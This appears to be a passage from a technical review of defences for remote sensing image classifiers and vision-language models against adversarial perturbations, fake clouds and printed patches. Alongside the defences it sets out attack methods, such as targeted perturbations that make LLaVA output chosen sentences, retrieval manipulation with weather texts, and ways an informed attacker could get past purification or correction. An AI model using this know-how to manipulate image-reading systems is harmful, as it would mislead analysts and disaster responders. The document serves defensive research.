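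Adversarial training also usually makes the model less accurate on clean images. An ordinary model may tell pasture from young crops by a slight difference in tint. If an attacker can reverse that difference within the perturbation budget, an adversarially trained model learns to ignore it, even though it helps on clean images.

### Scene classifiers

Xu and colleagues found that attacked scene classifiers give wrong labels with very high confidence. They were also the first to try adversarial training on these classifiers, which made the networks much more resistant on three sets of high-resolution images. But they tested the networks only against a simple fast gradient attack, and networks that withstand such an attack can still fail against one that takes many steps.

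*Reconstruction-Assisted and Distance-Optimized Adversarial Training* (2023) adapts adversarial training to two properties of overhead images. First, many classes look alike, such as medium and dense housing, so a small perturbation can make the network mistake one for the other. The method therefore trains the network to keep similar classes further apart. Second, objects vary greatly in size, so the method adds a second network that combines global features with local ones at several scales. This network removes perturbations from the attacked images to produce better training examples. On UC Merced and AID, the method resisted several attacks and did better than other defences.

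Adversarial training has since spread to other remote sensing models. An object detector outputs a class, a box and a confidence score, and training it to protect one of these can interfere with the others. In *Multi-task class-aware adversarial training for remote sensing object detection robustness*, Ci, Liu and colleagues train against attacks on all three together. *Towards Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Images* (2025) reports that perturbations affect some classes more than others, and describes a training method that adds random image transformations to correct this.

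All these classifiers and detectors have a fixed list of classes. A VLM also has to recognise things its developers never listed, which makes adversarial training harder.

### Fine-tuning a CLIP encoder

According to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of defences, standard adversarial training destroys CLIP's ability to classify images into new categories, because it breaks the link between images and texts. TeCoA, a method by Mao and colleagues, keeps the text encoder fixed and trains only the image encoder. For an attacked image $z$ of class $y$, it reduces

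$$\mathcal{L}_{TeCoA} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(\phi(z),\, t_y)\big)}{\sum_{k} \exp\big(\cos(\phi(z),\, t_k)\big)}$$

Here $\phi$ is the image encoder and $t_k$ is the text vector for class *k*. The training images come from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The encoder should still map an attacked photograph of a dog closer to the text vector for "a photo of a dog" than to the vectors for the other 999 captions.

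In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out two problems with this training. It takes only ImageNet's class names into account, so it can distort how the encoder represents everything else. And because cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, training can change lengths freely, although a VLM built on the encoder may depend on them. On clean images from 13 other datasets, the original CLIP averaged 73.1% accuracy. TeCoA lowered this to 60.0% with a training budget of 2/255 and to 54.2% with 4/255.

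Their own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor texts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{FARE} = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\|\phi(z) - \phi_{org}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

During FARE training, an attack alters each image to move its vector as far as it can from the one that the original encoder, $\phi_{org}$, gives the clean image. Training then adjusts the new encoder to bring the altered image's vector back toward that original vector. Average accuracy on clean images was 67.0% after training with perturbations of 2/255 and 61.1% with perturbations of 4/255. Under an attack at 2/255, the original CLIP got every image wrong on nearly all the datasets, while the two FARE encoders got 43.1% and 45.9% right.

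Newer methods are designed to preserve more of what CLIP learned in pretraining. Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, supplement FARE's loss with a second one that uses VLM-written captions of about 50 words instead of class names. Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, note that FARE penalises changes to the image vector equally in all directions. Their method, TRAG, gives a larger penalty to changes in directions where a text's vector would move if the text changed slightly. In their test on 16 datasets with a smaller CLIP encoder, TRAG averaged 59.6% on clean images and 35.1% under attack at 2/255, compared with 57.1% and 29.3% for FARE.

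### Replacing the encoder in a VLM

A VLM's language model gets all its information about the image from the encoder, so its answer should barely change if the encoder's output barely changes. FARE also keeps the output for clean images close to the original, so the adapter and language model still receive vectors they can use. Developers can therefore replace the encoder without retraining the rest of the VLM.

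Schlarmann and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5, the model from which GeoChat was developed, with its original image encoder and with a FARE encoder trained at 4/255. They tried to make the model output six chosen sentences, on 25 photographs each, with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 10,000 steps per attack. All 150 attacks succeeded with the original encoder, and none succeeded with the FARE encoder.

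The new encoder gave less protection against attacks that only had to make the answer worse. Schlarmann and colleagues measured caption quality with CIDEr, which scores how closely a caption matches captions written by people. LLaVA's score fell from 115.5 on clean photographs to 3.1 under attack at 4/255 with the original encoder, and from 102.4 to 40.9 with the FARE encoder. By analogy, a defended model reading satellite images might no longer report a false flood chosen by an attacker, but could still fail to mention an airfield.

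FARE's loss compares only the vectors CLIP uses to represent whole images, but LLaVA's language model receives patch tokens. The protection evidently extends to the patch tokens, probably because all the tokens pass through the same layers.

Transferred attacks hardly worked. Altered photographs that reduced the undefended LLaVA's score to 3.1 left the score above 105 when LLaVA used a FARE encoder. GeoThreat's perturbations might also fail against FARE, because GeoThreat computes them on undefended CLIP encoders. But the FARE encoders are public too, so an attacker who suspected this defence could add one to the surrogate models. GeoThreat's perturbation budget of 16/255 is also four times the largest used to train FARE.

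### Robust training from the start

Wang and colleagues suspected that a short round of fine-tuning on ImageNet fits the encoder too closely to that dataset, so they trained a CLIP model, ΔCLIP, adversarially from the start on captioned web images. The attack pushes unrelated images and captions towards matching, and the model learns to match the right ones anyway. To save computing, most of the training used images 112 pixels wide and only two attack steps. The last stage used images 336 pixels wide, four steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Training took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips, whereas FARE needs about 0.2% of the computing used to train the original CLIP.

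They then built a version of LLaVA on ΔCLIP and adversarially trained that as well, using attacks that alter the image so that the language model predicts the wrong next word. This second stage failed completely when they tried it on a LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder.

The two stages together gave the best protection against large perturbations. At 16/255, the budget GeoThreat used, Wang and colleagues tried 60 times to make each model produce a chosen sentence. They succeeded every time with the original encoder, 65% of the time with FARE, 27% with TeCoA and 3.3% (two attempts) with the most robust version of their own model. Some of the altered images for their models contained visible parts of the target text, apparently because the attack had to start writing the message into the picture.

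An attack can also have a low success rate because the model makes little use of the image. At 4/255, LLaVA with TeCoA never produced the attacker's sentence, but its captions scored only 65, compared with 121 for LLaVA with ΔCLIP.

### EuroSAT beside ordinary photographs

Researchers who train robust CLIP encoders usually test them on a range of datasets, often including EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten land-cover classes. Readers can therefore compare how the same attack affects the same model on satellite images and on photographs.

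The table gives accuracy as a percentage. The results for CLIP and FARE come from Schlarmann and colleagues, who trained and attacked FARE at 2/255. The results for ΔCLIP come from Wang and colleagues, who attacked it at 4/255.

| Dataset | Classes | CLIP, clean | FARE, clean | FARE, attacked | ΔCLIP, clean | ΔCLIP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 10 | 62.6 | 25.4 | 6.2 | 37.8 | 5.0 |
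| CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs) | 10 | 95.2 | 89.5 | 60.3 | 95.1 | 68.0 |
| DTD (textures) | 47 | 55.2 | 50.0 | 26.7 | 60.0 | 45.4 |
| Oxford Pets | 37 | 93.2 | 91.1 | 68.3 | 92.1 | 78.6 |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 77.9 | 70.5 | 26.0 | 91.7 | 88.0 |

Without a defence, CLIP scored 0% under attack on all five datasets. In the test by Cui and colleagues, the original CLIP also fell below 1% on every dataset, including EuroSAT. These results give no sign that overhead images are harder to manipulate than photographs. However, the attacks had full access to the model and counted any wrong answer as a success, so they were strong enough to hide a moderate difference. The tests also didn't measure how easily an attacker could make the model mistake one overhead scene for a specific other one.

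Defended models did much worse on EuroSAT's satellite images than on photographs. FARE lowered clean accuracy by 37 points on EuroSAT and by at most 9 on any other dataset in the same test. On attacked EuroSAT images, both FARE and ΔCLIP did worse than random guessing, which would be right about 10% of the time with ten classes. ΔCLIP was the most robust model on every other dataset in its table of nine.

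The newest methods still perform poorly on EuroSAT satellite images. Cui and colleagues compared seven of them and found accuracy on unperturbed images between 11% and 23%, down from 43.7% for the original CLIP. Under attack, accuracy was between 0.8% and 11.9%. A model that gave the same answer for every image would do about as well as the best of the seven did under attack.

Image size does not explain the result, because CIFAR-10's photographs are smaller than EuroSAT's images, at 32 pixels wide compared with 64. The need to recognise a whole place instead of an object does not explain it either. On SUN397, a set of ordinary photographs of 397 kinds of scene, TRAG's clean accuracy was 53.4%, down from the original 60.1%, and its accuracy under attack was 21.8%.

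A more likely reason is the training data. FARE, TeCoA and the other fine-tuning methods in these tables all used ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs of objects. The encoder learned to protect the features that matter in those photographs, and may have lost the ones that separate a pasture from a crop field. TRAG's directions also come from ImageNet's 1,000 class names. ΔCLIP, which learned from much more varied web images, kept more clean accuracy on EuroSAT than the fine-tuned encoders but was no more robust. Satellite images may be rare in web data, or faint differences in colour and texture may be inherently easy for an attack to reverse. The published tests cannot distinguish between these explanations.

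EuroSAT also covers only one kind of overhead image. Each pixel covers 10 metres of ground, so an image is 640 metres across, an airliner is under four pixels long and a car is smaller than a pixel. The classes, such as forest, river and residential area, depend mainly on colour, texture and broad shapes. The results are therefore weak evidence about images in which a model has to interpret objects together with their surroundings, such as an airport in AID or damaged houses in a drone photograph.

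The scores also vary a lot between experiments. Waseda and colleagues report 12.6% for their method on EuroSAT under attack at 4/255. Cui and colleagues report 1.6% for the same method at 2/255, with a different encoder. Another method, TGA-ZSR, scored 0.2% on clean EuroSAT images in the tests by Waseda and colleagues, which is so far below chance that something in the set-up probably went wrong.

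The EuroSAT results suggest that simply putting a FARE encoder into GeoChat may not work well. GeoChat's adapter learned to interpret the original encoder's vectors for overhead images, and FARE preserves vectors only for images like those used in its training. It would be better to run FARE on overhead images. FARE needs no labels or captions, so the shortage of captioned satellite images would not matter. For the small encoder that Cui and colleagues used, FARE took about three hours on two consumer graphics cards. GeoChat's encoder is larger and would take longer, but a university laboratory could easily run the experiment.

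### RemoteShield

No published work appears to have adversarially trained a remote sensing VLM. The closest is RemoteShield, which Min and colleagues trained to give the same answers despite cloud and fog in the image and differences in how users phrase their questions.

They started with the general model Qwen3-VL-8B and about 20,000 questions about overhead images. Each question has four versions:

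- the clean image with the original question
- the cloudy image with the original question
- the clean image with a reworded question
- the cloudy image with the reworded question

The model answers every version several times, and a scoring rule compares each answer with the correct one. A scene name scores 1 or 0, but a count can get partial credit. If the true number is 10, an answer of 11 scores 0.74, and an answer that is off by more than half scores 0. A box's score is its overlap with the correct box.

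Min and colleagues form a preference pair from the model's best and worst answers across all four versions of an image, then use that pair for both the first and last versions. If the model found a tennis court only in the clean image, that answer becomes the preferred one for the cloudy image too. When the task is to name the scene, a pair is informative only if the model was right for at least one version and wrong for at least one other.

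The model then learns from the pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which reduces

$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y^w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^l|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y^l|x)}\right)$$

The good answer is $y^w$ and the bad one is $y^l$. The model in training assigns an answer the probability $\pi_\theta$, and a frozen copy from before training assigns it $\pi_{ref}$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start of training the two models are identical, so the loss is 0.69. If the good answer becomes twice as likely and the bad one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.63.

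RemoteShield classified 75.13% of the AID scenes correctly with clean inputs and 70.73% with altered ones. Altering the inputs also lowered its score from 89.47% to 86.65% on answering questions and from 68.50% to 64.40% on drawing boxes around objects. On each task, it was more accurate on altered inputs than any other model tested.

Much of this advantage comes from higher accuracy in general rather than greater resistance to alterations. With altered inputs, RemoteShield lost 4.4 points in naming scenes and 4.1 in drawing boxes, while the original Qwen model lost 4.9 and 4.6. The difference was large only in answering questions, where RemoteShield lost 2.8 points and Qwen lost 13.0. A model can often answer those questions without seeing the image, so RemoteShield may mainly have learned to cope with the rewording.

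Min and colleagues tested variations of the method only on drawing boxes:

| Training | Clean | Altered | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen model) | 53.95% | 49.35% | 4.60 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on clean and altered inputs | 51.05% | 48.20% | 2.85 |
| Fine-tuning on the best answers only | 62.15% | 58.20% | 3.95 |
| DPO, answers from clean inputs only | 63.55% | 56.75% | 6.80 |
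| DPO, answers from altered inputs only | 64.65% | 57.10% | 7.55 |
| DPO, one answer per version | 67.00% | 60.65% | 6.35 |
| Full RemoteShield | 68.50% | 64.40% | 4.10 |

Altering the inputs reduced accuracy least after ordinary fine-tuning, but only because fine-tuning had made the model worse on clean inputs. Training on the best answers alone produced more than half of RemoteShield's gain on altered inputs, and contrasting them with failed answers produced the rest. The method also needs answers from both clean and altered inputs. With only one kind, the model still improved, but the alterations reduced its accuracy more than they reduced the original Qwen's.

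The main test used the same strength of cloud and the same four styles of rewording as the training. RemoteShield also did well when some letters in the question were replaced by identical-looking Cyrillic ones, a change it had not seen in training. It handled thicker cloud less well. Its accuracy in drawing boxes fell by 18.25 points over the full range of cloud strengths that Min and colleagues tried, about as much as the original model's.

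The RemoteShield paper includes no tests against optimised attacks. Training uses random clouds and does not search for the most harmful one, so it has no inner maximisation step. Adding a fifth version of each question, with an image altered by an attack like GeoThreat, would bring the method closer to adversarial training.

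## Cleaning and cross-checking images before they are interpreted

Users of a commercial VLM can process each image before the model receives it, or check the model's answer against other evidence. They usually cannot change the model, which adversarial training and RemoteShield require.

Filters such as JPEG compression or a slight blur need the least computation of any kind of processing, but a filter that preserves large, smooth shapes also preserves a fake cloud. JPEG compression weakened AdvCloud and FogFool, but Han and colleagues found that CloudWeb kept most of its effect after compression, resizing or mild blur.

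### Adding noise in order to remove it

Purification replaces the filter with a model that has learned what clean overhead images look like. Yu, Ghamisi and Xu (2023) use a diffusion model in *Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models*. They add random noise to clean images in up to 1,000 steps and train a network to predict the noise at each step so that it can be subtracted.

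To clean a suspicious image $x_{adv}$, the method first adds noise up to a chosen level $m$:

$$x_m = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_m}\; x_{adv} + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_m}\;\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar\alpha_m$ shrinks as the noise level rises, so less of the image remains. The network then removes the noise in $m$ steps. If the noise is strong enough, it overwhelms the perturbation, and the network fills in what clean images usually contain.

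Yu and colleagues try noise levels from 10 to 120. With the default settings of the software they used, the noise has a standard deviation of about 2% of the colour range at level 10 and about 19% at level 120. GeoThreat changes each value by at most 6%, so noise at the higher levels should mask its changes.

They would also hide small objects. A car that is three pixels long and a little over one pixel wide covers about four pixels. At level 120, the noise averaged over four pixels still has a standard deviation of about 9% of the range, and a grey car on a grey road may differ from the road by less than that. The noisy image then doesn't show whether the car was there, and the network may well generate an empty road. Yu and colleagues warn that too much noise destroys detail, but they tested only scene classification and land-cover mapping. Nobody seems to know how purification affects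 counts of cars or damaged houses.

The table shows the percentage of scenes that the classifier ResNet-18 classified correctly under five of the seven attacks tested. It scored about 96% on clean images from both datasets. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for a small change that makes a wrong class more likely than the right one.

| Attack | UC Merced, no defence | UC Merced, cleaned | AID, cleaned | AID, cleaned by a model trained on UC Merced |
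|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 33.9 | 78.0 | 66.5 | 54.9 |
| Iterative FGSM | 0.0 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 37.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.0 | 66.9 | 57.3 | 38.6 |
| Mixcut-Attack | 8.3 | 54.2 | 34.8 | 23.8 |
| Mixup-Attack | 3.6 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 23.2 |

Purification restored a good part of the accuracy, but it did worst against Mixcut-Attack and Mixup-Attack, the two attacks computed on a surrogate network. An outsider would probably have to work this way. A diffusion model trained on one dataset did noticeably worse on another (last column), which matters for anyone who works with images from many places and cameras. On AID, an older method called PSGAN, which trains on attacked images, protected ResNet-18 better than purification did against five of the seven attacks.

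The results for mapping land cover are also mixed. On aerial images of Vaihingen in Germany, Mixup-Attack cut the share of pixels that the network PSPNet labelled correctly from 83.59% to 48.20%, and cleaning raised it to 72.15%. On satellite images of Zurich, cleaning lowered the same network's score under the same attack, from 54.88% to 53.12%. Yu and colleagues mention that very bright pixels, which are common in the Zurich images, can lead to uneven denoising. (Their figures for a rival denoising network on Zurich are identical to those for Vaihingen, presumably through a copying error, so that comparison is worthless.)

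The defence is called universal because one diffusion model handles every attack on a dataset, but the noise level still depends on the attack. The method chooses this level by cleaning 100 attacked images at each candidate level and comparing the classifier's internal features for the results with those for unattacked training images. A defender would therefore need a batch of images known to come from the same attack. In practice, most images would be unattacked and the attacked ones would not be labelled. The published tables cover only attacked images, so the defence's effect on accuracy for unattacked images is unknown.

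Some of these attacks used the classifier's parameters, but none used the diffusion model's or otherwise accounted for the cleaning. An attacker who knew about the cleaning could include the noise and its removal in the gradient calculation and average over many random draws. This would take far more computing but would favour perturbations that survive cleaning. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying Counterattacks*, note that existing defences of this general kind, which act only when the model is in use, remain vulnerable to attacks designed to defeat them.

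### Removing an adversarial cloud

A cleaning network can train on the attack it is supposed to remove, rather than only on clean images. Sun and colleagues trained DefenseNet to turn images with AdvCloud's adversarial clouds back into the clear originals. The network also trains on a second version of each attacked image, with random noise added to the cloud's thickness and brightness, so that it does not adapt too closely to one exact attack.

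DefenseNet's cleaning raised the detector DAFNet's score on images attacked with AdvCloud from 0.257 to 0.823. That is almost the same as DAFNet's score with ordinary cloud (0.825) but well below its score on clear images (0.905). So the cleaning removed the damage from the attack, but for this detector it did not make up for what the cloud itself hid.

Results were less consistent against attacks that DefenseNet had not seen in training. Cleaning raised DAFNet's score from 0.138 to 0.724 against PGD, but only from 0.133 to 0.327 against VMIFGSM, a variant of FGSM designed to transfer better. Cleaning also lowered the score on ordinary cloudy images from 0.825 to 0.775, which matters because most cloudy images a system receives will not have been attacked. A version built on an existing haze-removal network avoided this drop, scoring 0.832 on ordinary cloudy images and 0.818 on attacked ones.

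Sun and colleagues describe DefenseNet as a white-box defence, but this means only that it was trained on the attack. AdvCloud was not optimised against DefenseNet, since its gradients came only from the detector and the network that penalises unnatural clouds.

DefenseNet might work less well against CloudWeb, because a cleaning network has to predict what lies under thick cloud. A wrong prediction could be worse than the cloud, since an analyst can see that cloud is hiding part of the image but has no reason to doubt a sharp picture of an empty field.

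### Covering a patch

A patch is easier to deal with in one respect, because it occupies a small area that software can look for. The PAD method searches for regions that compress unusually or share unusually little information with their surroundings, and covers them. SHIELD relies on JPEG compression instead. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested both on the side-street images of cars that Du and colleagues had used for their printed patches.

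The detector, YOLOv3 fine-tuned on 780 images from the site, found cars without patches with an average confidence of 0.96. A patch computed on an earlier version of the detector lowered this to 0.36. SHIELD raised it to 0.42 and PAD to 0.48, both still below the usual detection threshold of 0.5. The patch was made smooth so that it would survive printing and distance, and this also helps it survive compression and look like an ordinary surface to PAD. Covering a patch on a car's roof also covers much of the car. In one example, PAD found only one of two patches, and the detector still missed the car whose patch PAD had covered.

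A stronger patch, computed on the fine-tuned detector, lowered confidence to 0.30 or less with each of these defences. Wang and colleagues call this patch defence-aware, but it was not fully adapted to PAD and SHIELD because they computed it without the cleaning step. A patch designed to get past PAD as well could do more damage.

Filling in the covered area with plausible content, as photo-editing software does, would give the detector a complete-looking image, but the new content would be invented. The software might correctly paint a car roof, or it might paint tarmac and leave the car hidden, as the attacker intended.

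### Correcting CLIP's output

CLIP turns an image into a single vector, so a defence can also correct the vector and leave the image alone. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *AGC*, do this without any training. Their method, Adaptive Geodesic Correction, makes 32 copies of the image and tilts each one at random, as if someone had photographed it from a slightly different angle. Tilting disturbs a perturbation more than it disturbs the scene. The average of the 32 copies' vectors serves as an anchor, and the method moves the original vector $z$ towards it:

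$$\tilde z = \cos(\beta\theta)\, z + \sin(\beta\theta)\, u$$

The angle between $z$ and the anchor is $\theta$, and $u$ is the direction from $z$ toward the anchor. $\beta$ sets how far $z$ moves in that direction. At 1, $z$ lands on the anchor, and above 1 it goes past it. The method sets $\beta$ between 0.45 and 2.25, and uses a larger value if the copies agree with each other but differ from the original, because this pattern suggests an attack. For example, with an average difference of 0.5 and agreement of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, $\beta$ is about 1.3.

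Li and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, including EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. Their PGD attack, with a budget of 4/255, reduced undefended CLIP's accuracy on EuroSAT to zero. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| CLIP encoder | Clean, no defence | Clean, corrected | Attacked, average of 32 tilted copies | Attacked, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 35.8 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 93.4 |
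| ViT-B/16 | 42.2 | 36.0 | 14.8 | 97.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 55.1 | 52.0 | 27.8 | 89.0 |

The high accuracies in the last column are suspicious, because a defence that merely removed the attack could do no better on attacked images than on clean ones. With the correction, the smallest encoder classified 93% of attacked images correctly but only 30% of clean ones.

Li and colleagues do not explain this. The most likely reason is that the attack depends on the correct label. In such tests, PGD is given the correct label of every image and pushes the image's vector away from it, even if CLIP had already misclassified the image. Reversing that push and going past the starting point would move the vector towards the correct label. Averaging the predictions for the same kind of tilted copies does not go past the starting point, and it got only 10% to 28% right, compared with about 10% for random guessing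 among ten classes.

If this explanation is right, the method would be much less effective against a targeted attack such as GeoThreat. GeoThreat pushes an image towards a chosen target and never uses the correct label, so reversing the push could at best restore the original answer. The method would probably not react to CloudWeb at all, because a cloud still looks like a cloud when tilted, so the copies would agree with the original.

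Li and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the correction. Such an attacker could compute the gradient through all the steps above, or might push the image slightly towards its correct label so that the correction overshoots into a wrong one. The correction suits CLIP-type models and retrievers such as GeoRSCLIP, but not GeoChat, whose language model receives patch tokens rather than the vector that the method corrects.

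Jiang and colleagues instead attack the image a second time. They build on TTC, a method that needs no label and adds a small perturbation to move the image's vector as far as possible from where the attacker left it. To improve TTC, they mix the gradient with a random direction at right angles to it, so that the counterattack explores more possibilities. To decide how strongly to intervene, they add random noise to the image several times and measure how much its vector turns. They write that a large turn suggests an attack, but their formula contradicts this by applying the full counterattack when the turn is small. When Li and colleagues tested the original TTC on EuroSAT, it helped very little, with at most 3% of attacked images classified correctly.

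### Whether context helps the defender

The best evidence from object detection suggests that a defence should make a model use scene context less. Fu and colleagues argue instead that using context makes a model harder to attack, which would mean a defence should increase its use.

ARMOR, Wang and colleagues' defence, trains the detector to rely less on a car's surroundings. After ordinary fine-tuning, it blacks out everything outside the labelled cars and trains on what remains. It also puts patches of random colours on the cars, so that the detector learns to recognise cars with something on the roof. The last phase brings back the full images, because a detector trained only on blacked-out ones reports cars throughout the background.

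Wang and colleagues tested each part of ARMOR against patches computed on the defended detector itself. The detector's average confidence was 0.14 after fine-tuning with simulated weather. Random patches raised it to 0.25, training on blacked-out images raised it to 0.59, and the complete method reached 0.62. On cars without patches, the complete method lowered confidence from 0.96 to 0.92. With printed patches on real cars, computed without knowledge of the defence, confidence was 0.75 with ARMOR and 0.38 with ordinary fine-tuning. ARMOR fell further behind on motion-blurred images without patches, scoring 0.65 compared with 0.95 for the fine-tuned detector.

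ARMOR is the only defence in this section whose designers tested it against an attacker who knew about it. They also varied the attack in five ways, and the most effective version lowered confidence to 0.48, just under the detection threshold. So ARMOR makes a patch much less reliable, but a patch can still work.

Ignoring the surroundings helps to find a car, presumably because a car can be recognized wherever it is. The surroundings are more useful for identifying a scene, since a patch on one aircraft leaves the rest of the airport visible. A system could therefore ask about separate parts of the image and look for one that doesn't fit with the others.

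The same check could fail against a perturbation that covers the whole image, because it relies on context the attacker has not altered. M-Attack optimises random crops so that each one comes to resemble the target. The parts of the image would then be consistent with each other but all wrong.

### Checking what a retriever finds

Han and colleagues suggest several checks for systems that look up text before answering, but report no tests of them. In one, the system retrieves texts for the original image and again for a harmless variant, such as a slightly blurred or dehazed copy. With $R(x)$ the set of texts for the original and $R(T(x))$ the set for the variant, the instability is

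$$1 - \frac{|R(x) \cap R(T(x))|}{|R(x) \cup R(T(x))|}$$

If the two sets of five texts have four in common, they contain six different texts in total, and the instability is 1 − 4/6, or 0.33. A high value together with a sudden rise in weather texts would raise an alarm.

Their results show two problems with this check. Blurring a clean image nearly always changes its top five texts, so ordinary images might look unstable too. CloudWeb's weather texts also tend to remain after blurring, so the suspicious texts could be the stable ones. Comparing the image with a dehazed copy is more promising because dehazing might remove the weather texts, though it would also remove them when the cloud is real.

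Another proposal is to rank weather texts lower unless the other retrieved texts agree on what kind of place the image shows. The system would not have to decide whether a cloud is real, because it should identify an airport under cloud as an airport in either case.

### Other dates, other sensors and maps

Unlike most photographs, a satellite or aerial image can usually be checked against other images of the same place. If a model reports farmland where last month's image and the map both show an airport, the system can pass the image to a person. To get past this check, an attacker would have to alter the older images and the map too, or pick a false description that fits them.

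Comparing an image with earlier ones of the same place works best for things that change slowly. Airports rarely turn into fields, but floods, fires and collapsed buildings appear suddenly. Disaster responders are looking for differences from last month's image, so a false flood would look to them like a real one.

Comparing an image with one from a second sensor can help expose tampering. Radar works through cloud, and calm floodwater usually looks dark in a radar image because it reflects the signal away from the satellite. A flood faked in a colour image would not appear in a radar image from the same day. A cloud added only to the visible colours would be missing from the infrared bands that many satellites record at the same moment. These checks need a second image taken at about the same time and with a similar level of detail, which is not always available. A radar image with 10-metre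 pixels can confirm a flood but is too coarse to show whether a car is missing.

How a system combines its sensors matters as much as having them. Suppose a model adds up evidence for "airport", with 3 points from the colour image and 2 from the radar image. If an attacker changes the colour image so that it contributes −6, the total falls to −4 and the model reports something else, even though the radar image is unchanged. A network that merges its inputs in a more complicated way has the same weakness if one input can outweigh the other. If the system instead interprets each image separately, it identifies farmland in the colour image and an airport in the radar image, and the conflict is visible.

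The separate interpretations also have to be independent. Two VLMs that both use a CLIP encoder may make the same mistake on the same altered image, because perturbations transfer between such encoders.

### Signed images

A digital signature lets anyone check whether an image file has been altered, without having to infer this from the image's content as the methods above do. The satellite operator computes a short code from the file and signs it with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if an attacker changes even one pixel by one level. Knowing about the signature doesn't help an attacker who lacks the key, so signing is much stronger against informed attackers than any cleaning method above. If readers had expected a signature, they would also have noticed that the altered Google Earth picture of the base in Bahrain had none.

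Legitimate processing, such as resizing, also changes pixels and invalidates the previous signature. Every processing step therefore needs its own key and a record of what it did, and the final check has to happen on the copy that the model receives. An insider at the operator could still sign an altered file. Images from claimants' drones or social media may not come from a trusted camera that can sign them. A signed image of a car with a printed patch on its roof also passes every check, because the image accurately records the scene.
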